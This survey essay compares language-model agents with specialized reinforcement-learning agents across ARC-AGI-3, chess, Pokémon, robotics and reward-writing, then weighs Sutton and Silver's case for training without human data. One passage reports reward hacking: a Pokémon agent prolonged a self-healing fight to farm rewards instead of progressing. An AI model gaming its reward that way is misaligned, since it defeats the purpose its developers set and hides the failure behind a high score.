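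These scores come from the public games, which ARC Prize excludes from its official ranking. Anyone designing a harness can study those games, and ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Results from a tailored harness can be misleading. In ARC Prize's early tests, one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another.

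### How Astra played

Astra's notes show that it worked quite differently from StochasticGoose. ARC Prize found that Astra developed a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one game, it wrote a line listing which coloured mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, in what order and by how much. In another, it kept track of the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

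ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what had happened on screen. Astra wrote its world model as programs while playing the game for the first time, whereas DreamerV3's world model consisted of network weights.

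With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. ARC Prize now thinks frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

Astra was much more expensive than a person, though. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before small bonuses.

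### Exploration, memory or practice

This history could mean that language models learned to explore between March and September 2026. They may also have been able to explore already, and better memory management revealed it. Or developers may have trained them on many similar games.

Memory accounts for a good part of the rise, since Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, but it doesn't explain all of it. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra never fell below 96.7% on the harder ones. Han and colleagues' harness later raised Sol's score to 99%, so a better harness can partly make up for a weaker model, at least on games its designers can see.

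*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check with 70 new games that also hide their rules and goals. Most of the games are unpublished. Each screen is a short string of text, so an entire game usually fits into a model's memory, and the basic harness keeps the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. Extra tools and more elaborate harnesses did not help models on the hardest games. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules raised its wins from 18 to 69, which confirms that the main difficulty was discovering the rules.

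They also remade five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, though not exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official benchmark in March, completed every level of all five games. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for the humans. Some ability to explore was therefore present well before Astra, although the early scores did not reflect it.

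Practice on similar games is harder to test for. Battleday and colleagues speculate that developers now train frontier models by RL in so many environments that a new short game falls somewhere between games the model has already practised. Private test games prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but not from practising on similar games. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour for each number, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours.

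If practice is the explanation, RL on games is partly responsible for what language-model agents can do in unfamiliar games. Their skill might also decline in games that differ more from those in training. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show how far the skill extends, because its games are small and always respond to the same action in the same way. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not evidence of human-level general intelligence. On the 20 hardest games in DiG-bench, all the models tested in the basic harness together won only nine, while each of the 20 was beaten by at least one person on a first attempt.

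## Chess, Pokémon and robots: where specialized agents keep a place

An ARC-AGI-3 player has to learn a new game within a few hundred actions, which leaves little time for practice. Chess allows far more, because its rules do not change and simulating a game takes very little compute. AlphaZero practised on 44 million games. Chess is therefore where specialized agents are most likely to keep an advantage over language models, and they still win by a wide margin. The comparison is less clear in Pokémon and robotics, because many of the best systems there combine the two kinds of agent.

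### How well language models play chess

Language models were poor at chess until recently. Liu, He and colleagues, in *ChessArena*, had 13 of them play more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested the stronger reasoning models of 2025, but mainly against an engine weakened to between 250 and 750 Elo points, which is a beginner's level. (Elo ratings predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, with draws counting as half.)

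Google's Game Arena, a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle, lets language models play each other. According to the chess news site Chessdom, the models get the position as text and must choose legal moves without tools or other help. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash later led the ranking, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. But the ranking only compares language models with each other, so it does not show how far they are from a good human player or an engine.

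Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen made that comparison in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026). Each model played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths, and the researchers converted the results to the rating scale of the chess site Lichess.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN (a language model joined to a chess network) | 2697 |
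| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a strong club player, but at these ratings it would score only about 4.5 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster. Engines are much stronger than grandmasters. Chessdom reports that Stockfish has passed 3700, but that rating is probably on a different scale, so the 1,500-point difference is not a reliable measure of the gap. With 32 games per model, the ratings in the table could easily be off by a hundred points. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are newer than the models tested and may play better.

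The models' individual moves look better than their ratings suggest. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time and QUEEN 97.1%, where a mistake is a move that cuts the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. But if every move carried the same independent risk, Gemini would get through 40 moves without a mistake in about 1% of games, and QUEEN in 31%.

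### Why self-play and search win

AlphaZero relies on search and self-play, and chess suits both. Search needs an exact simulation of the game, which is easy to write when the rules are fixed. Self-play can supply as many training games as the developers want, including games with positions that no human has reached or written about.

A language model's training text covers many openings and famous games, but most games soon diverge from these. The model then has to work out the consequences of moves in words while keeping track of up to 32 pieces. It may even fail to write down a move properly. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers contained no validly written move, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. AlphaZero cannot make this error because it chooses only among legal moves.

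Search is only part of the explanation. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, plays at a near-superhuman level without search, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. Its network has just 240 million weights. The network must therefore have learned during training much of what a search would find.

Chess engines cannot explain their moves, so Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, which combines Leela with a small general-purpose language model, SmolLM3-3B. They trained new connections that let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the board as it writes. Training began with questions such as which pieces can give check, and continued with sample explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

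The researchers then improved the model in seven rounds. In each round, the model suggested three promising moves for a position and explained the position that would follow each. Another language model merged these into a single explanation of the original position, which the researchers discarded if Stockfish rated its recommended move worse than the model's first choice. They trained the model on the remaining explanations so that it would give the better answer directly, much as AlphaZero trains its network to predict the moves its search favors.

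QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. When the researchers replaced Leela with a text description of the board at the start of this process, the rating fell to 514, which is what they assign to a model that loses every game. Most of QUEEN's playing strength therefore seems to depend on the specialized network. QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its handling of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61, though models may well overrate their own writing.

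### A small RL agent in Pokémon Red

Pokémon is much less suited to self-play from scratch. In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, the player explores a large map, trains a team of creatures, fights turn-based battles against gym leaders and then faces the Champion. The story has no opponent of equal strength for the player to learn against, and the important successes are hours apart.

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with about two million weights to play roughly the first fifth of the game. They used PPO, the RL algorithm that ByteDance later used for UI-TARS-2. At each step, the agent receives a small greyscale screen, a map of where it has been, its creatures' health and levels, and a list of completed events, then presses one of seven buttons. The researchers skipped an early errand that requires backtracking and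 normally started the agent with Squirtle, a creature well suited to the first gym.

They also broke the distant goal into smaller rewards. The agent earned 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 for each new square of the map it explored. It also earned points for restoring its creatures' health and raising their levels. Without the exploration reward, the agent reached none of the milestones. When that reward was ten times larger, the agent explored almost exclusively and rarely beat the first gym leader.

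With the chosen rewards, the agent beat the first gym leader in 99% of games and reached the second gym's city in 85%, but beat that gym's leader in only 27%. It took about 25,000 steps to reach the city, while skilled human players took about 11,000. No standard agent finished the whole section, but a version with memory did in 21% of games. Each training run for that version took 24 days on ordinary processors, compared with about 36 hours for the standard version.

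The rewards also led to reward hacking. An agent that started with Bulbasaur, a creature that can drain health from its opponents, learned to fight a bat that also drains health. The fight could continue almost indefinitely, and every recovery earned a reward. This agent never reached the second city unless the researchers removed the healing reward.

When Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its starting Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, which is weak against the first gym leader but stood a step or two closer than the others. The method discounts later rewards so heavily that the agent effectively plans about 333 steps ahead, and the first gym battle is more than 3,000 steps away. Someone who had read a strategy guide would choose better without having played the game.

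None of the agents got past a small tree that blocks the way to the third gym. The player has to find the item that teaches a tree-cutting move, use it on a suitable creature, and then select the move from a menu while standing in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game rewards these steps, so the researchers would have had to design another reward.

RL can probably go much further with more help. *RL Algorithm and Policy* describes another Pokémon Red agent, with about five million weights, that reads the contents of its bag, its creatures' moves and thousands of event flags from the game's memory. Its inputs include events from much later in the game. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, credit RL with completing all of Pokémon Red, but the paper they cite, by Pleines and colleagues, covers only the opening section. RL also remains hard to use. Mudireddy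 and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, describe training as brittle, with agents that get stuck in loops or keep opening menus, and set their own agent the modest goal of winning the first battle.

### Language models that finished the game

Language models have completed Pokémon games even though the people running them did not train them on the games. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes how Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red. The first run took 813 hours, and Zhang changed the harness whenever the model had difficulty. A second run with the finished harness took 406.5 hours. The second run better measures what the system could do alone, though the harness still contained what Zhang had learned during the first.

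Later models did better. Karten and colleagues report that GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps and that Gemini 3 Pro completed a Pokémon game in 173 hours. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that showed it only the screen. Pleines and colleagues' agent had more help in one respect, because it received its progress through the story as a separate input.

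The language model's step counts cannot be compared with the RL agent's, because the language model may press several buttons in one step. The RL agent is faster and cheaper to run. Its network of two million weights can choose a button almost instantly, while Gemini's second run lasted nearly 17 days. But Gemini also completed the other four-fifths of the story, including errands that nobody had designed a reward for. As with Voyager in Minecraft, its training data presumably included many guides to the game, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar games.

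### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues ran a contest in 2025 for both specialized and language-model agents that drew more than 100 teams. In one half, agents played two-player battles on Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator. Each player chooses a team in advance and reveals it gradually, so a good player has to guess what the opponent hasn't shown yet.

RL and search agents won this half easily. Of the 16 places in the final tournaments, 13 went to teams that had extended the organizers' RL agents. PA-Agent won one tournament with RL that began by imitating recorded human battles and relied on them less in each round. FoulPlay won the other with a tree search over possible moves and guesses about the opponent's hidden team, drawing those guesses from records of human teams. Neither result supports learning from scratch, since both winners used human data.

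Time limits made the language models look worse than they were, because the models often ran out of time or switched to a simpler method to avoid doing so. The organizers have since added a ranking with much longer limits. Even so, Karten and colleagues find that specialized agents are far ahead in battles. Their best RL agent is expected to beat a randomly chosen human player 82% of the time under the first-generation rules and 71% under the much more complex ninth-generation rules.

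Win rates against people on Showdown can be misleading because the site matches players of similar strength, so all but very weak players win about half their games. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) discusses one example, an earlier language-model agent that won 49% of its games there. The 82% and 71% avoid this problem because they are estimated win rates against a randomly chosen opponent.

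The other half of the contest was a race to the first gym victory in Pokémon Emerald. The game kept running while an agent decided what to do. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

| Player | Time (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz (winner, scripts refined by RL) | 0:40:13 |
| Average human | 1:22:05 |
| Best team using only a language model and harness | 1:29:17 |
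| Organizers' harness with Gemini 3 Flash | about 2:24:00 |

Heatz first had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each. The team trained small networks to copy the scripts, then used RL to make them faster. The language model therefore supplied the early successes that RL needs, as paid demonstrators did for CC-Net. The second-place team used only RL, with rewards tied to the milestones, and took nearly twice as long as Heatz.

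Heatz won more through quick decisions than through good planning. Its agent took 1,608 actions, while Deepest, a language-model team that finished fifth, took only 649. If the game had paused for every decision, Deepest might have won. The times also leave out the hours Heatz spent training for this one route.

Language models without a harness made essentially no progress, and the organizers found that models in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code also lost track of the game. These were 2025 models, and newer ones might perform differently. In the organizers' own harness, the language model chose a destination and called a pathfinding program to work out the route. This is the simplest way to combine a language model with a specialized system. A chess-playing language model could likewise call Stockfish and play at a superhuman level without understanding chess any better, which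 is a good reason for Game Arena to ban tools.

### Robots: slow planning and fast movement

A robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes its next action. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model built from Gemini 2.0 and divided into two parts. The larger part runs in a data centre and interprets the camera images and the instruction. The smaller part runs on the robot and turns the result into movements.

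The team cut the larger part's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a movement, but it can send the robot 50 commands a second because it plans a short sequence of movements at a time. DeepMind similarly favored speed when it chose a small Gemini model for SIMA 2. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one model does the high-level reasoning and a separate vision-language-action model carries out the movements.

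The 2025 system learned its movements by copying people who controlled robot arms remotely for thousands of hours, and neither part of it learned them by RL. RL in simulation is more common for walking, where a delay of 250 milliseconds can be too long. An object in free fall drops about 30 centimetres in that time, so a robot that trips has to react sooner. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a controller in simulation for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Its network takes about 25 microseconds to compute a movement, roughly a ten-thousandth of Gemini Robotics' delay, and runs 200 times a second on the robot's own processor.

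Simulation suits walking because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, and a program can easily measure whether it moved at the requested speed. Folding a shirt is harder to simulate and to score, which is probably why developers rely more on human demonstrations for such tasks. A walking controller also doesn't need to process a user's words. A language model can send it a destination, and the controller can handle the leg movements.

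Specialists without general pretraining can also compete at some robot-arm tasks. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned its model separately for six difficult tasks, using 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each, and it succeeded 79% of the time on average. The team also trained a different kind of network from scratch for each task, using the same demonstrations. These networks were competitive at the simpler tasks, such as scooping nuts, but did poorly at folding an origami fox, packing a lunch box and spelling words with tiles. When the team trained the Gemini Robotics design from scratch on the same demonstrations, it failed at all six tasks. A few thousand examples were apparently too few for such a large model without broad earlier training.

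### Language models that write the rewards

Pleines and colleagues had to design rewards by hand, and their agents exploited one of them. Language models can do some of this work. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated environment and a task description, and asked it to write the reward as a program. RL then trained an agent with each proposed reward. GPT-4 received the training statistics and wrote improved rewards, much as Voyager rewrote its programs after an error.

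Agents trained with GPT-4's rewards outperformed those trained with rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. In one demonstration, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. People still had to supply the measure of success used to choose among the rewards. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also used the language model to set how much to vary the simulation's physics, such as friction, so that the controller would work outside the simulation. The resulting controller let a real robot dog walk on a yoga ball.

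In this arrangement, a language model helps build the agent but doesn't help run it. The finished controller is as small and fast as one trained with a hand-written reward, and it has none of the language model's knowledge of people or computers. Heatz's racing agent is similar, except that its language model wrote the first version of the behaviour instead of the reward.

### When a specialized agent is worth training

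Speed can settle the matter by itself, since a correct movement that arrives after the robot has fallen is useless. For slower tasks, the choice depends largely on how often the agent will do the same thing. Suppose a specialized agent costs $F$ to develop and $c_S$ each time it runs, while a language model that does the job equally well costs $c_L$ per run. The specialized agent is cheaper after

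$$n = \frac{F}{c_L - c_S}$$

runs. If it costs $10,000 to develop and almost nothing to run, and the language model costs $5 per run, it pays for itself after about 2,000 runs. That could be a good investment for a walking controller on a fleet of robots and a poor one for an agent that plays through Pokémon once.

Cheap simulation lowers $F$ and can make the specialized agent better than any language model, as it has in chess. Without a simulator, developers have to pay for demonstrations or risk damaging expensive machinery during training. A goal that keeps changing raises $F$, because the specialized agent may need new rewards and more training after each change, while a language model may need only a new instruction. The tree in Pokémon Red, for example, would have required new rewards and more training.

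Eureka and Heatz suggest that language models can also reduce the human labour included in $F$. As language models improve, people may therefore train more specialized agents for narrow jobs, even while the language models take over understanding requests and deciding what to do.

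## The case for learning without human data

In most of the comparisons so far, agents did better when they started with human data, either recorded play or text. Some leading RL researchers think this advantage is temporary. They expect agents that learn from their own experience to overtake agents built on language models, much as AlphaZero overtook programs that relied on human knowledge of chess and Go.

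### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, invented many of RL's standard methods. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computing power eventually work best, by a large margin. If computing power were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years researchers have so much more of it that the general method works better. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down, so they should build in only methods for discovering that complexity.

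Language models fit this lesson awkwardly. They use enormous computing power, so many people cite the essay in support of them. But in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that they also build in a lot of human knowledge, and that the supply of it is limited to what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to scale further, which would make language models another case of a method built on human knowledge being overtaken.

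Patel put to Sutton the view, held by Yao and Karpathy, that text gives an agent a prior good enough to succeed sometimes, after which RL can take over. Sutton thinks this is the wrong place to start. He argues that a prior is a first guess that can turn out true or false. AlphaZero's estimate of who will win is such a guess, because the result of the game shows whether it was right. A model that predicts text learns what a person would say, but gets no feedback on whether that was the right thing to say. Sutton's view is that there is nothing for the model's prior knowledge to be about, because it has no goal.

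This description fits a model fresh from pretraining, but it fits much less well once developers train the model further with verifiable rewards. The reward then defines success, and training can test the model's habits from pretraining against it. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to computation, while an agent has to learn how the physical world works by acting in it. UI-TARS-2 and SIMA 2 started from language models and then learned from the results of their actions, though only in software and games.

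His historical objection is harder to dismiss. He says that in every past case researchers could have started with human knowledge and added a scalable method later, but in practice this has always turned out badly. He suspects people become attached to the human-knowledge approach, but admits he is speculating. If that is the cause, the problem lies with the researchers, and a laboratory aware of it could try to avoid it.

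Sutton also argues that the world is too big to teach an agent everything in advance. Like Yao, he wants agents to learn on the job. He wants their weights to change as they work, with no separate training stage. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* contains the reply that the whole system can learn continually even if the language model does not. Voyager's skill library worked this way, and so did Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Notes can clearly get an agent through a game, but it is much less clear that they could replace the experience a person gains from years in a job.

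Patel also asked why DeepMind's game-players needed separate training for each game. Sutton answered that their developers had not been trying to build one agent for all of them. He said that for a person, chess and Atari are just different situations in a single world. But he also said that no current method reliably makes a network generalize well from one situation to another, and that when networks do, it is because researchers kept adjusting them. This is a serious gap in his own programme, since an agent that learns everything from experience depends on that kind of generalization.

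### How much did AlphaGo gain by dropping human games?

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by learning to predict human players' moves and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, used self-play alone. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin credit this change with raising the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A program rated 1,300 points lower than its opponent should score about one point in 1,800 games.

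But several other things changed at the same time. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) also reports a rating for an intermediate program, AlphaGo Master. It had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and kept some hand-written features.

| Program | Starting point | Design | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
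| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Older | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Newer | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | Newer | 5,185 |

The step between the two programs that started from human games accounts for 1,119 of the total gain of 1,446 points. Dropping human games might explain much of the other 327, but AlphaGo Zero dropped the hand-written features at the same time. It still won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, so learning without human games was at least no handicap.

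In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the starting point, using Go on a small 9×9 board. They trained one agent by RL from random weights. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players and then trained by RL, with a penalty for moving too far from the play they had imitated. The agent trained from scratch won every game against an agent trained only by imitation, 66% of games against one trained with a mild penalty, and 92% against one with a stricter penalty.

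Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both approaches could reach the same level. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that the penalty hurts performance. Developers of language models often need one anyway, because without it a model can drift into gibberish that still earns a high reward.

In Minecraft, by contrast, the same kind of penalty helped VPT's agent. Human examples probably matter less in Go because self-play produces a winner from the first game.

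### Pretraining by reward

Han and colleagues think language models are stuck in the way their imitation-trained Go agents were. A model that learns to predict the text "5+3=8" may pick up which characters tend to follow each other without learning to add. Training it on rewards afterwards may not undo such habits.

They tested this with simple tasks in obscure programming languages, explaining the rules in the prompt. In a language with only eight commands, five models printed a two-letter word in at most 13% of attempts. OpenAI's o1, which had much more RL training, succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts, but it sorted a list of five items only 1% of the time. The results favour RL, but they do not show that starting without pretraining is better, because o1 was also pretrained. The models tested also date from 2024, and Claude Opus 5's results on DiG-bench suggest that newer models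 are much better at working with unfamiliar rules.

Han and colleagues propose replacing text prediction with RL from the start, but say doing this directly in language is infeasible. A language model with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer by chance about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. They would therefore begin with artificial tasks that use very few symbols. With four symbols and answers five symbols long, a random guess is right about once in 1,000 attempts, which is frequent enough for RL to learn from.

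The tasks would gradually get harder and use more symbols. The researchers would then keep the network's middle layers, which they hope contain general reasoning skills, and replace the input and output layers so it could work with language. Facts would go in a separate memory that the network learns to search.

Nobody knows which artificial tasks would work or how to carry the skill over to language, and Han and colleagues list both as open questions. They point out that starting training with computer code seems to help language models reason, but people wrote most of that code. They believe human text limits a model, and they acknowledge that badly chosen artificial tasks could do the same.

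### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a broader and more moderate case. They argue that models have nearly exhausted the useful human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that imitation can't produce knowledge people don't have. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits. People moved past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

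They want to reward an agent for the results of its actions instead of for experts' opinions of those actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what already seems good, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. An agent meant to improve a user's fitness might be rewarded for changes in heart rate, sleep and steps over many months. The user's satisfaction would help determine how to combine these measurements.

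Go and chess need none of this, because their rules provide an exact simulator and an unambiguous score. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the RL agents of the 2010s never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. They answer that the world is full of measurable signals, such as profits, exam results and energy use. But an easily measured signal can still be the wrong thing to reward. The Pokémon agent, for example, prolonged a fight to collect healing rewards. Silver and Sutton expect people's complaints to correct a bad reward over time, though they offer no guarantee. This would work only if people notice the problem before it does serious harm.

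Experience outside a simulator is also slow to gather. If each attempt at a real task took a day, 10,000 copies of an agent would need 12 years to make as many attempts as the 44 million games in AlphaZero's chess training. Silver and Sutton say that this slow pace could limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, which may be good for safety. The slow pace also gives developers a strong reason to start with what people already know.

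Silver and Sutton's essay predicts that experience will far outweigh human data, but despite its reputation, it does not call for training agents from scratch. A language model that went through an extremely long period of RL would also fit the prediction. The agents they describe could also have more knowledge of themselves than AlphaZero has. Silver and Sutton hope that such an agent would notice when its behaviour worries people and change it, which would require some understanding of people and of its own effect on them.

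### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, is probably the most general agent trained from scratch. DreamerV3 can learn many games but has to train separately for each, whereas AdA adapts to a new task without changing its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes how it learned to do this.

AdA moves around simulated 3D rooms containing simple coloured objects. A task might be to bring two objects together when one of them does not exist yet. The rules for producing objects may be hidden, so the agent has to discover which other objects create the missing one when they touch. It gets several tries at the same task and remembers what happened in earlier ones. Training rewards its results over all the tries, so the agent does better if it experiments early and uses what it has learned later. The training system also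 selects tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability, which reduces the problem of sparse reward.

AdA adapted to new tasks of this kind about as quickly as people did. The team says there are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, all combinations of the same limited set of shapes, colours, room layouts, goals and rules. Tests on new combinations show that AdA can learn unfamiliar rules within this world, but not that it could learn to do things the world leaves out, such as the reading needed to use a web browser.

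The team first trained its largest networks to imitate a smaller agent that had learned from scratch. So a prior was useful even here, although it did not come from people. Sutton makes a similar point when he tells Patel that a digital agent would need to go through childhood only once, because developers could copy the result.

### AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with a companion system for geometry. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people, and that its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more, about 1,000 times as many as people had supplied.

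But according to DeepMind's 2024 announcement, AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, which DeepMind combined with AlphaZero's RL algorithm. A version of Gemini translated about a million existing mathematics problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. People therefore supplied the pretraining text, the first proofs and many of the problems, while AlphaProof found most of the proofs itself. Lean could check those proofs exactly, just as the rules of Go could determine who won AlphaGo Zero's games.

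The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means only that DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, though the name invites comparison with AlphaZero. The company applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, RL raised the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The starting score matters because a model that already solves about one problem in six gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce.

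R1-Zero is good evidence that a language model can learn to reason at length without copying people's worked solutions, but not that it could do so without being trained on human writing. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some worked examples when it trained the main R1 model.

### Ineffable Intelligence and its neighbours

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the most ambitious attempt to do without human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he left DeepMind to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver also knows training on human data well. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he had a central role in building Gemini.

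Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had added six people it calls cofounders. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, which began by imitating human games.

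Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the investment, say that Ineffable will use no pretraining or imitation, and that its agent will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". The outcome depends heavily on what the company puts in that world. If it is as simple as AdA's, the agent may learn little that is useful elsewhere. The agent will still learn from human knowledge if its world is full of people and documents, though through interaction rather than pretraining. Huang and Lin support their case with Silver's earlier work at DeepMind, and Ineffable does not appear to have published results of its own.

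Other new companies share Silver's dissatisfaction with current training but not his rejection of human data. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones* (2026). It wants models that need far less data, which is different from needing no human data. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, has raised $110 million for systems that keep improving as companies use them. It builds on existing models and has a person approve every change.

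### Results that would decide it

The evidence for Sutton and Silver's view would be much stronger if an agent started with random weights, trained without human text or demonstrations, and then did open-ended work on ordinary computers as well as a language-model agent with similar computing power. The agent could still encounter people and their writing while it worked. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though people are part of that experience. Another superhuman board-game player would add little evidence, because both sides already agree that self-play works for board games.

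If Han and colleagues' proposal worked at all, that would be a smaller success. For it to work, a network trained by reward on artificial tasks would have to either learn language from much less text than usual or improve more under RL than a text-pretrained network of the same size.

The case for starting from language models would become stronger if extended RL took them well beyond human knowledge and if they also kept learning while deployed. The most informative test would repeat the comparison between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero on an open-ended task, using the same network and learning algorithm for both agents but pretraining only one on human data. The pretrained agent would almost certainly lead at first. If the other agent overtook it as training continued, Sutton would be right that human knowledge eventually hinders learning. If the other agent only caught up, pretraining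 would still be useful because it reaches the same performance sooner. A failure by Ineffable alone would be weaker evidence, since the company could run out of money before its agent had learned enough to overtake pretrained ones.

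## What reinforcement learning still does in frontier training

Silver's attempt to do without human data is unusual. The leading developers still pretrain their models largely on human writing and then apply RL. Some publish almost everything about the RL stage, while others publish very little.

### How developers build a frontier model in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed only an outline of how it trained its flagship model. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, told reporters that Astra involved the company's largest training run "by far" and its first pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

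OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the EU's AI Act, gives broad ranges for the data, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI's earlier models generated some of this material, and experienced professionals created examples of office work. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says its alignment work ran from choosing pretraining data to grading attempts during RL.

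The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published far more. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models and comes with their data, code and intermediate versions. The largest has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token.

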